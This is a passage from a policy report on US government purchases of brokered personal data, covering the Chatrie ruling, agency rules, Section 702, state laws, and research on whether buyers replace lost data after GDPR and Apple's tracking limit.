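The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that a single stop at a doctor's office does not reveal the reason for the visit. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that even a short record can show a trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that the Amendment's protection does not depend on how much data the police take. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on the service. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, and that people do not give up their privacy by using a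 phone in ordinary ways.

Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search. They left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

### Whether buying the data is a search

Just Security reports that agencies take the position that the warrant requirement applies when the government compels a company to produce records, but not when it buys them. Some of the wording in *Chatrie* supports this position. Kagan wrote that the police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information". An agency that buys data from a broker isn't demanding it, because the broker can refuse to sell.

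Defenders of these purchases can also argue that an agency is buying only what any advertiser could buy. In 1989 the Supreme Court allowed police to look into a greenhouse from a helicopter because anyone flying over could have seen the same thing. *Carpenter* also did not address collection for foreign affairs and national security, which gives the Defense Department another argument that the FBI could use for only some of its work.

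Opponents can quote the same passage of *Chatrie*, where Kagan also wrote that the police conducted a search when they "gained access" to the data. The warrant compelled Google, but the court was protecting Chatrie's privacy, and the police would have learned just as much about him if they had bought his location data from Google. The Supreme Court also rejected the idea that information people share through their phones can be "freely passed on to the government", a phrase that fits a company selling data willingly better than one handing it over reluctantly.

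The helicopter comparison also has a weakness, because a person who leaves a hole in a greenhouse roof can guess that somebody might look in, but Ruth had no reason to think that a weather app was supplying her location data for sale. Brokers could point out that users also consulted Location History themselves, as a kind of diary, whereas Ruth has never seen the broker's file. But most people never see their cell-tower records either, and *Carpenter* protected those.

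In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, Solove (2026) answers "maybe" to the question of whether agencies can still buy data from brokers. He finds three tests in the opinion: what kind of data the government gathers, how it gathers the data and how much it takes. Any one of them can be enough to make the gathering a search. The second might allow a distinction between buying data and demanding it, but the other two would not.

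Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result as the majority for a different reason. According to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), he treated Chatrie's location history as one of the "papers and effects" protected by the Fourth Amendment, even though Google kept it for him. On that view, a court would have to ask whether a broker's file on Ruth belongs to her and, if so, what right the broker had to sell it to the police.

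The reasoning in *Chatrie* therefore supports requiring a warrant for data purchases more strongly than its wording does. To side with the agencies, a court would have to explain why a payment changes what people can reasonably expect, and if it sided with Ruth it would have to decide which purchases need a warrant. *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law, so a ruling in Ruth's favour might protect the record of her clinic visits but not the record of her buying folic acid. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent, however, that the majority's logic could extend to someone's Amazon purchases.

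The question was still open when Solove wrote in November 2026. Cushing's *3rd party doctrine* describes an August ruling in which a federal judge in Mississippi upheld the rejection of warrants for "tower dumps", which demand records of every phone that used a particular cell tower. Those warrants also sought to compel a company, so the ruling does not help much with purchases. *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from NACDL, the association of criminal defence lawyers that litigated the case, sets out new arguments for its members to try, so more tests may follow.

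But a defendant can challenge a purchase only if he finds out about it, and an agency that uses bought records to choose whom to investigate may never show them to a court. Don Bell of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight told CyberScoop on the day of the ruling that Congress still needed to outlaw warrantless purchases.

### What agencies buy

FBI Director Kash Patel told the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available information and uses it in law enforcement, according to FedScoop's *data acquisition*. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that the purchases include location data.

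Most of what the public knows about other agencies comes from journalists, leaked or released documents and one official audit. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* collects reports about the Department of Homeland Security, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Just Security collects reports about the military.

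| Agency | What it bought or used | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Commercial data, including location | Director's testimony, 2026 |
| CBP, ICE and the Secret Service | Location data from phone apps | Inspector general's report, 2023 |
| CBP | Data from online advertising, to track movements | Press report |
| ICE | A database of insurance claims and medical bills | Press report |
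| Homeland Security | Airline passengers' flight records | Press report |
| Special Operations Command | Location data from a Muslim prayer app and other apps | Press report, 2020 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Phone location data, including from the United States | Press report, 2021 |
| Several military branches | A database of internet traffic | Press reports and lawmakers' documents |

The prayer app had more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The internet traffic database grows by over 100 billion records a day, some of which include a person's browsing history or the contents of messages. The Defense Department has acknowledged that it buys commercial data but has not said how much.

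The inspector general found that the three Homeland Security agencies in the second row had not followed the department's privacy policies, or written sufficient ones, before they bought and used the data. This audit is stronger evidence than a press report because the auditors worked inside the department, though it covers purchases from several years ago.

Homeland Security has also had to defend the legal basis for its purchases. In a letter quoted by EPIC, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that the department was "contorting itself" to distinguish bought location data from the cell-tower records in *Carpenter*. The groups also asked Thomson Reuters to stop selling CLEAR, its database of personal records, to federal law enforcement. EPIC's *Join comment regarding OMB's request for information* argues that purchases let agencies get around both federal privacy statutes and the Constitution.

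In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, published its first public report on their purchases of personal data. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) describes the report as short, with figures on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and some of what they spend. Federal law enforcement publishes nothing comparable. Patel's testimony confirmed that the FBI buys data, but it did not show how many people's records the FBI holds or how often agents search them.

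### What AI changes about bought data

During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights groups and anti-war demonstrators, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Without any field offices, an AI agent could try to identify the users of 100,000 phones for about $224,000, based on the $2.24 per attempt that Thees and colleagues paid in their test with simulated location data. It would fail to identify many of them, as it did in the test.

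POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* describes a demonstration for congressional staff in which a simple AI agent used data available from brokers to build a dossier on a person and map their movements within seconds. POGO wanted Congress to restrict government purchases of this data. The demonstration showed that an agency could do this, but not that any agency had. Agencies have published very little about how they use language models on purchased records.

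A Just Security article predicts that language models will change where searches begin. An investigator used to start with a suspect and look for records about him. With a language model, an analyst can start with a trait and ask for everyone in the data who has it, such as people likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. The article cites a study of five language models that overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20 to 60 per cent. It also notes that an analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one.

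A search of that kind would produce many false matches even if the model were quite accurate. Suppose an agency buys data on a million phones, and 100 of their owners are planning violence (the numbers are invented). The model finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The agency then has a list of 10,089 people, of whom 9,999, or more than 99 per cent, are innocent. If it puts everyone on the list under extra scrutiny at the border, the innocent people it stops are unlikely to learn why.

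A warrant requirement would prevent most such searches, because an agency would need probable cause concerning particular people before it could look.

### The rules agencies have written for themselves

The intelligence agencies' own rules originated with a panel whose report became public in 2023. According to CBS News, the panel wrote that commercial data was becoming more useful to intelligence and more sensitive, and that the agencies needed "more refined policies". Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, promised a framework, and her office published one in May 2024.

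The framework gives extra protection to "sensitive" data. A dataset qualifies if it contains a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans. It also qualifies if it records more than a minimal volume of Americans' activities and those activities establish a "pattern of life" over an extended period. The rules do not define a substantial volume or say when a record amounts to a pattern of life. Just Security points out that they do not list location data as sensitive, so each agency decides.

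Suppose an agency buys two hours of location data for the few hundred phones at a political rally. It could treat the data as ordinary by deciding that a few hundred people are not a substantial number and that two hours is not an extended period. Under *Chatrie*, police who demanded the same data from Google would be carrying out a search.

For sensitive data, the framework lists controls such as restricting access, requiring written approval and deleting information about Americans. Agencies choose among these too. Deletion may also protect people less than it used to, because a language model can sometimes identify a person from the data that remains. The framework does not address this.

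ODNI's policy memorandum *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) has since replaced the original framework. According to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, the memorandum requires annual reports to Congress and a public report every two years, and it received a technical amendment in February 2025. It covers only intelligence agencies, so it does not govern ordinary police investigations or ICE arrests.

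The U.S. Congress could make some of these rules binding. H.R. 5167, an intelligence bill, has sections on overseeing commercial data purchases, auditing what agencies spend on them and purging Americans' records that agencies collect incidentally. These provisions would govern what agencies do with purchased data but would not require agencies to get a warrant before buying it.

The rules on AI have become less detailed. In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum and framework on the use of AI in national security, which covered commercial data. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded both and issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The new memorandum requires agencies to use AI in ways consistent with civil liberties and privacy law, but it does not explain how. A framework with more detailed safeguards was due in September 2026. Even a strict framework might have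 little effect on purchases if agencies continue to regard them as lawful, because a duty to obey privacy law does not restrict purchases that the law allows.

### The official case for buying

Officials defend the purchases mainly by arguing that the data is already for sale. ODNI (2024) says that foreign adversaries are among the buyers and that the information "often provides critical intelligence value". Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, says the FBI should use data that anyone can buy, according to *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people* (2026). In guidance to its units, U.S. Space Force (2026) calls commercial data a "fundamentally essential" source but warns that the data can expose information about Americans.

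It would be odd if a Chinese company could study the movements of American soldiers and the Defense Department could not examine the same records to see what they reveal. But that is at least as good a reason to stop the sale to everybody, which the 2024 law on foreign adversaries does in part. Mistaken identity can also do more harm when the government buys the data, because an immigration officer can detain the wrong person, while an advertiser would only show them the wrong advertisement.

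The officials' statements also include no figures for how often purchased data has solved a crime or prevented an attack. Classified reports may contain such figures, but without access to them, outsiders cannot weigh the value of the purchases against the harm to privacy.

A warrant rule would probably end most bulk purchases of location data but still allow narrower requests about particular suspects. A judge has to know whom or what the police mean to search, and no warrant could sensibly cover the movements of a million people. Supporters of reform understate this effect when they answer that they would not forbid access to anything, since an agency could still get a warrant.

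### Congress and the lapse of Section 702

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. In August, EPIC (2026) urged two Senate committees to advance it. *Chatrie* may have widened the bill's reach, because more kinds of location data now require a warrant.

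Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, have since introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require federal agencies to get a warrant to buy personal information. Other members have introduced rival bills. Their best chance of passing one has been to attach it to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the government badly wants.

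The Section 702 programme targets foreigners abroad, but it also collects their messages with Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme.

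None of this collection involves a purchase, but reformers want one bill to address both ways the government gets Americans' data without a warrant. On 17 April 2026, a bipartisan House majority rejected both an 18-month renewal without reforms and a five-year renewal that POGO says would not have restricted purchases. Congress passed short extensions of the law until it lapsed on 12 June. Sledge (2026) recounts in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that by then President Trump had briefly put Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, in charge of ODNI, and Democratic support for renewal had collapsed.

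Collection continued after the lapse because a special court approves the programme a year at a time, and its March 2026 approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Agencies also kept buying data from brokers, because those purchases never depended on Section 702.

Supporters of the programme want to renew it before the new Congress takes office, when Democrats will control both chambers. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before the new year because he expects the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

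On 12 November the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill, require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages and restrict purchases from brokers. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) covered the campaign. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

The House and Senate were still negotiating the defence bill on 18 November and had not decided whether to include the renewal of Section 702. No vote on the renewal had been reported by 4 December. If it passes with the defence bill and without reforms, supporters of a limit on purchases will lose the leverage that a must-pass law gave them. If the renewal does not pass, the new Congress will have until mid-March to act, when the court's approval runs out.

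The dispute over Section 702 has led to public counts of how often the FBI searches the programme's data for Americans' communications. These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, after Congress and the bureau tightened the rules, and rose to 7,413 in 2025. Nobody outside the government can compile similar counts for searches of records that the bureau has bought.

### Whether state laws reach government buyers

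A state can restrict data purchases by its own police. In 2025, Montana barred state and local agencies from paying for data such as a person's precise location unless they have a warrant or another recognised ground, such as consent. The law restricts the buyer, so it applies wherever the broker is based. But a state generally cannot tell a federal agency how to investigate, so FBI agents in Montana can still buy this data.

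States can indirectly limit federal purchases by regulating the sellers. When a broker deletes a Californian's file after a DROP request, it can no longer sell that file to ICE or anyone else. But DROP protects only people who sign up, and about 98 per cent of Californians have not. A sale ban would protect everyone in the state from these purchases, provided it covers sales to the government.

Maryland may be a test of whether banning the sale of sensitive data limits government purchases. *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reported on 20 August that advocates accuse brokers of breaking the state's ban by selling such data to police and federal immigration agencies. The ban applies even if the person has agreed to the sale, so the brokers could not rely on consent that an app obtained.

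Brokers would have other defences. State privacy laws commonly let companies cooperate with law enforcement, and a broker could argue that selling data to the police counts as cooperation. That argument seems weak if the police merely paid for access to a database and did not ask about a particular crime. Brokers could also argue that a state may not cut off a federal agency's suppliers, or that the ban restricts speech. If these arguments failed and Maryland enforced its ban, immigration officers would lose a source of data on people in the state without any change in federal law.

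## Whether buyers turn to other sources of data

Even if Maryland's ban did cut off immigration officers, they would still want to know where people were. An insurer that loses driving records still has to price its policies, and an advertiser that loses one list of customers will look for another. The last term in the formula for supply-side rules is therefore the share of lost data that buyers replace.

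If its broker stops selling, the company that screened Ruth Hallam could go to another broker. It could also gather the data itself, for instance by asking applicants to install an app, or buy a company that already holds the records. It could have an AI agent search the public web for information about each applicant, or order court files and other records from government offices. It could even buy stolen data, though that would be a serious risk for a business with clients and auditors.

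| Replacement | What would show that buyers had switched to it |
|---|---|
| Another broker | Rival brokers gain the customers of a seller that has stopped |
| The buyer's own data | Companies ask their customers for more data, or buy firms that hold it, soon after losing a supplier |
| Public data read by AI | A broker's former customers start paying for web searches on the same kinds of people |
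| Government records | Requests for records, agreements to share data between agencies, or warrants increase |
| Stolen data | Sales or prices on criminal markets rise where a ban applies and not elsewhere |

Any of these changes could also have other causes, since companies have been collecting more data of nearly every kind for years. Good evidence comes from comparing buyers that lost a data source with similar buyers that did not.

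It is difficult to tell whether data brokers' customers switch to other sources, because sales between companies are private. Online advertising is easier to study because researchers can see which outside companies' code runs on a website or in an app. The best studies examine the start of Europe's GDPR in 2018 and Apple's 2021 limit on tracking across apps. Both mainly affected advertisers, who may behave differently from other buyers such as stalkers or the police.

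### Europe's law and the number of trackers

A typical website relies on outside companies, or vendors, to sell its advertising space, count its visitors and load its videos. Each visitor's browser contacts these vendors directly and often sends them an identifier, so software that visits a site can list its vendors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used this method on more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, before and after the GDPR took effect on 25 May, connecting as if from France.

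A week after the law took effect, the sites' links to vendors had fallen by 15 per cent. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and the study's measure of market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. A vendor can gain share while losing customers. Suppose one large vendor works for 60 websites and two small ones work for 20 each. If the large vendor loses three websites and the small ones lose six each, the total number of links falls from 100 to 85, but the large vendor's share rises from 60 to 67 per cent.

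Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent. The website owners themselves therefore seem to have favoured the large vendors, perhaps because they expected better service or less legal risk.

By the end of 2018 both overall figures had returned to their earlier levels, and only advertising vendors still showed an effect. Their links to websites, which had at first fallen by 24 per cent, were still down 6 per cent, and their part of the market was 6 per cent more concentrated than before the law. The rebound could mean that sites found replacements, or that they went back to their old vendors when nobody punished them. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

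Vendor use had also grown for more than a decade before the GDPR, so it might have risen further without the law. To allow for this growth, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the law with those that were not.

| Average trackers per website | Before the GDPR | After | Increase |
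|---|---|---|---|
| EU websites | 16.6 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
| Other websites | 9.3 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

The EU websites would have ended up with 26.7 trackers if they had added as many as the others. They had about four fewer, a reduction of 15 per cent. More than half of the reduction was in trackers that collect and share personal data, the kind most useful to brokers. The number of advertising trackers did not fall significantly. In a much larger sample of 29,735 sites, the reduction was only about one tracker per site, so the main result may overstate the law's effect.

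Miller and colleagues also found no increase in concentration. Large providers lost more than two trackers per site, while small ones lost almost none. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, still lists greater concentration as a possible effect of the law. The initial increase is well documented, but the evidence that it lasted is weak outside advertising.

Profiles do not necessarily get worse when companies see fewer cookies. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, used records from a company that predicts whether visitors to travel websites will buy something, and shows advertisements for rival sites to those who probably won't. The company recognises returning visitors by their cookies. After the GDPR, it saw 12.5 per cent fewer cookies on European sites, relative to sites elsewhere, because some people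 had refused consent. But the share of remaining visitors who reappeared under the same identifier was 8 per cent higher.

One likely reason is that some of the people who refused used to protect themselves by deleting their cookies. Suppose a site sees 100 cookies in a month. Ninety belong to 90 people who never delete them, and 45 of these people come back. The other ten belong to three people who delete their cookies after every visit, so each visit looks like a new person who never returns. The site can follow 45 per cent of its cookies. If those three people refuse consent, their ten cookies disappear and the figure rises to 50 per cent, even though everyone else behaves as before.

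Advertisers bid more for the remaining visitors, which made up for some of the lost revenue, and the company's predictions did not become significantly worse. People who refused consent escaped its tracking, but everyone else remained at least as easy to profile as before. A deletion request through DROP probably does not have this side effect, because it removes a real file on a named person rather than many false ones.

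### Apple's limit on tracking

Apple's rule was a company policy, not a law, but it is a cleaner experiment. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app cannot read the phone's advertising identifier. The prompt is the same in every app, and apps cannot stay in Apple's store if they track people without showing it. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Kraft and colleagues estimated that the share of trackable users in the United States fell from 72.6 to 17.9 per cent.

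If Ruth had refused, her weather app's bid requests would not have contained her identifier. They could still have included her coordinates, because a separate setting controls location. But the broker would have had no ready-made code to connect her clinic visit with her journey to work the next day or her purchases at the supermarket.

Companies had other ways to recognise people. In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of 1,685 apps, one from before the rule and one that the developer had updated to comply with it. They examined the code and recorded the data each app sent in its first 30 seconds. The average number of tracking libraries (ready-made code that collects data for outside companies) barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.6 per app.

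Kollnig and colleagues also found apps that used fingerprinting, which combines details such as a phone's model and settings to identify a single device. Servers turned these details into an identifier that several apps could share, which Apple's policies forbid. The researchers downloaded the updated apps in October 2021, so the study covers only the first six months of the industry's response.

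Later evidence suggests that many developers turned to data that users give them directly. The economist Reinhold Kesler has followed about 580,000 iPhone apps since 2021. According to PPC Land's report on his July 2026 paper, among apps that survived until 2025, the share that disclosed collecting data linked to a user's identity rose from 10.4 per cent at first to 24.1 per cent in 2025. Part of that increase reflects better disclosure, because many more apps had filled in Apple's privacy labels by then. Apps that entered the store after the rule were also more likely than older ones to collect such data, mainly names and email addresses, but missing labels may explain some of that difference too, since an old app that nobody has updated may not have one.

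An email address can largely replace an advertising identifier, because companies can match hashed addresses, as Ruth's supermarket and broker did. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) found that after Apple introduced the framework, developers used slightly more sign-in code and slightly less code for earning money from ads. The number of apps in the store fell at first but soon recovered.

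These replacements did not make up for what advertisers lost. Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, examined the advertising and sales of thousands of online shops. On Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, click rates for campaigns that relied on data about what people did in other companies' apps and websites fell by 37 per cent relative to campaigns that did not need such data. After a fall of that size, an advertiser would have to show its advertisement 59 per cent more often to get the same number of clicks.

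Advertisers responded by moving about five percentage points of their spending to Google. Even so, the shops that had relied most on Meta lost 39 per cent of their revenue over the next 18 months, compared with less reliant shops, mostly because they found fewer new customers. These shops had a strong incentive to find a substitute and 18 months to do it, so their losses are good evidence that substitution can be far from complete. The losses are also a cost of the rule, and small firms suffered the most.

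Meta itself recovered over several years. In Mobile Dev Memo's *Does Apple police fingerprinting?*, the analyst Eric Seufert credits changes in Meta's strategy, but he also raises the possibility that Apple failed to enforce its ban on fingerprinting. If so, some of what looked like adaptation to Apple's rule was evasion.

### When Facebook dropped brokers' data

In March 2018, Facebook announced that it would close Partner Categories, a tool that let advertisers choose audiences using data from brokers such as Acxiom. The announcement came soon after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. Advertisers could also choose audiences using Facebook's own data or their own customer lists. MarTech's *Facebook’s removing third-party targeting data* (2018) reported that about half of Facebook's 1,200 targeting criteria came from outside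 sources.

Facebook's closure of the tool removed only one of the three types of targeting data listed in Axios' *Facebook shutting down third-party ad targeting tool* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that Acxiom expected to lose as much as $25 million in the next financial year. From 1 October, advertisers would have to make their own deals with a seller such as Oracle, according to Digiday's *Ad buyers prepare for headaches after Facebook cuts off third-party data*.

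An advertiser could therefore use the same kind of data as before but had to negotiate a contract for it, which was easier for a large retailer than for a small shop. Some advertisers may not have bothered, since purchased audiences were often not worth their price, as Neumann and colleagues found when they tested brokers' labels.

All of this comes from news reports around the time of the announcement, and Acxiom's figure was a forecast. The reports show which substitutes advertisers had, but not how many advertisers used them or whether Facebook's own data became more valuable.

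### What followed the enforcement cases

The FTC's orders against five location companies left dozens of other sellers in business, possibly with records of the same phones. The German journalists got their free sample of location data from an American broker months after the FTC announced its cases against X-Mode and InMarket. Their reporting shows that location data was still on offer, but not that any of X-Mode's customers had moved to that broker.

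The Kochava settlement also leaves room for the company to collect data itself. Francis explains that the ban on selling data about visits to sensitive places does not apply if the company has a direct relationship with the person, she has expressly consented, and the data helps provide a service she asked for. Those conditions are strict, but some state broker laws have looser ones. If Ruth lived in Oregon and the broker bought the weather app she uses, she would become its user, and the state would no longer treat it as a data broker in relation to her.

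Francis warns that if accepting a company's terms of service is enough to create a relationship, the loophole might also cover data the company collects about the same person outside the app, for example through a tracking pixel on another website.

Insurers kept their other sources of information about drivers when General Motors stopped selling its records. If the allegations in the Texas lawsuit against Allstate are right, an insurer that owns a data broker may not need a carmaker's data. But the allegations concern a source insurers could use alongside the General Motors data, so they do not show that any insurer replaced that data with it. The documents in which insurers explain their prices to state regulators would be a better place to look for such a switch.

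A buyer can also stop buying data and later start again, as the FBI did. In March 2023 Christopher Wray, then the bureau's director, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it had once bought advertising-derived location data for a pilot project that was no longer active. Three years later, Kash Patel confirmed in testimony that the bureau was buying commercial data again. His testimony does not show whether the FBI went back to an earlier supplier or found a new one.

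The FTC's orders against X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy and Mobilewalla had been final for more than a year by March 2026, but they had not prevented those purchases. The exemptions in Gravy's order may have allowed it to sell to such customers.

Montana's 2025 law on police purchases of data may provide a better test, because courts keep records of warrants. If police there apply for more location warrants than before, and police in neighbouring states do not, the law has probably led police to replace some purchases with warrants.

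### Whether bans drive the trade underground

CIPL warns that bans drive the trade underground. That would happen only if buyers turned to criminals or sellers hid what they do.

The buyers in the advertising studies mostly found legal replacements, such as Google's advertisements and the email addresses of their own customers. Large companies have strong reasons to avoid stolen records. An insurer, for example, could not easily admit to a regulator that it used a hacked database to set prices.

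Fingerprinting after Apple's rule is the closest thing to an underground trade in these studies, because some apps appeared to comply while identifying people in a forbidden way. That supports part of CIPL's warning, but it may reflect weak enforcement as much as the rule itself, since Apple could have removed the apps. Concealment also happens without a ban. CalPrivacy has fined brokers for failing to register, a requirement that doesn't prohibit any sales.

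Criminals are the buyers most likely to use stolen data, but some already combine it with data from legitimate brokers. A ban on sales would stop them from buying the broker data, and over time it could leave fewer files to steal. CIPL notes that a breach at one large broker can expose hundreds of millions of records.

Data that thieves already have will stay in circulation, and some of it stays accurate for years. A stalker who can't buy an address from a people-search site might find it in an old leaked database, and it will still be correct if the victim hasn't moved. A leaked record of a phone's movements loses much of its value within months, though it can still reveal a past visit to a clinic. A ban on selling addresses is therefore more likely to push determined buyers towards stolen data than a ban on selling location records would be.

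The warning that bans will push buyers toward stolen data is plausible for a small group of committed buyers, but so far it has little support for the trade as a whole. One test would be to compare the prices of stolen records about people in Maryland and in a similar state, before and after Maryland's ban.

### When the substitute is worse

The formula for supply-side rules assumes that a replacement record does as much harm as the original, but often it will do less. In the invented example from the start, buyers replaced 40 per cent of the data they lost and harmful profiling fell by 9 per cent. If the replacements did only half as much harm as the originals, the effect would be the same as replacing 20 per cent, and harmful profiling would fall by 12 per cent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8).

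Replacement data can also cause more harm than the original data. Neumann and Tucker found that data collected directly from users identified some business customers better than purchased audiences did. If replacements cause a quarter more harm, the reduction in the example falls to 7.5 per cent.

Whether buyers switch also depends on cost, particularly when the substitute is an AI agent. Chen and colleagues built profiles from the public web for less than $3 each. A stalker with one target could easily afford that, but a fraudster who wanted profiles of 100,000 people might have to pay almost $300,000. The fraudster would also need a list of names, and would seldom find out from the web who has dementia. Restricting brokers' lists should therefore hinder mass fraud more than stalking, although the difference will shrink as AI becomes cheaper.

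Some substitutes for brokered data give people more control or give a court the chance to object, though somebody still collects the data. A driver who installs an insurer's app knows it is there and can delete it, whereas General Motors' customers learned about the sale of their records from their premiums or the news. Police who need a warrant have to persuade a judge.

### Data in fewer hands

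Large companies that can replace purchased data with their own may gain from restrictions on the trade. Johnson and colleagues cite a figure that Google and Facebook already received 56 per cent of global digital advertising spending in 2019. After Apple's rule took effect, Google's share of the online shops' advertising budgets grew. Kollnig and colleagues point out that Apple's definition of tracking exempts what a company does with its own users' data, and that Apple does some forms of tracking. *Balancing privacy and platform power in the mobile ecosystem* (2026) warns of "walled gardens", closed systems in which the owner sets the rules.

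A large platform that collects its own data can profile people without buying or selling any, so broker registers and sale bans may not affect it. It can also combine records of searches, messages, purchases and movements that several brokers would otherwise hold separately. If it used this data to set prices, customers would have few places to go instead.

Concentration also has some advantages for privacy. Regulators can watch a few large companies more easily than the 660-plus brokers on California's register, and a well-known company has a reputation to lose. The police need a warrant to make Google search its users' location records, whereas federal agencies maintain that they can buy similar records from a broker without one.

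Competition regulators have begun to act against Apple. France fined it €150 million in March 2025 over the design of its tracking prompt, and Italy fined it €98.6 million that December. In August 2026, Germany's competition authority made Apple's commitments to change the prompt legally binding for seven years, monitored by an independent trustee, according to Subscription Insider's *Apple to Change App Tracking Rules After German Probe*. The German case was about whether Apple treated other companies' apps less favourably than its own services. A prompt that is fairer to those companies could lead more people to accept tracking, which would return to the market some of the data that Apple's rule had removed.
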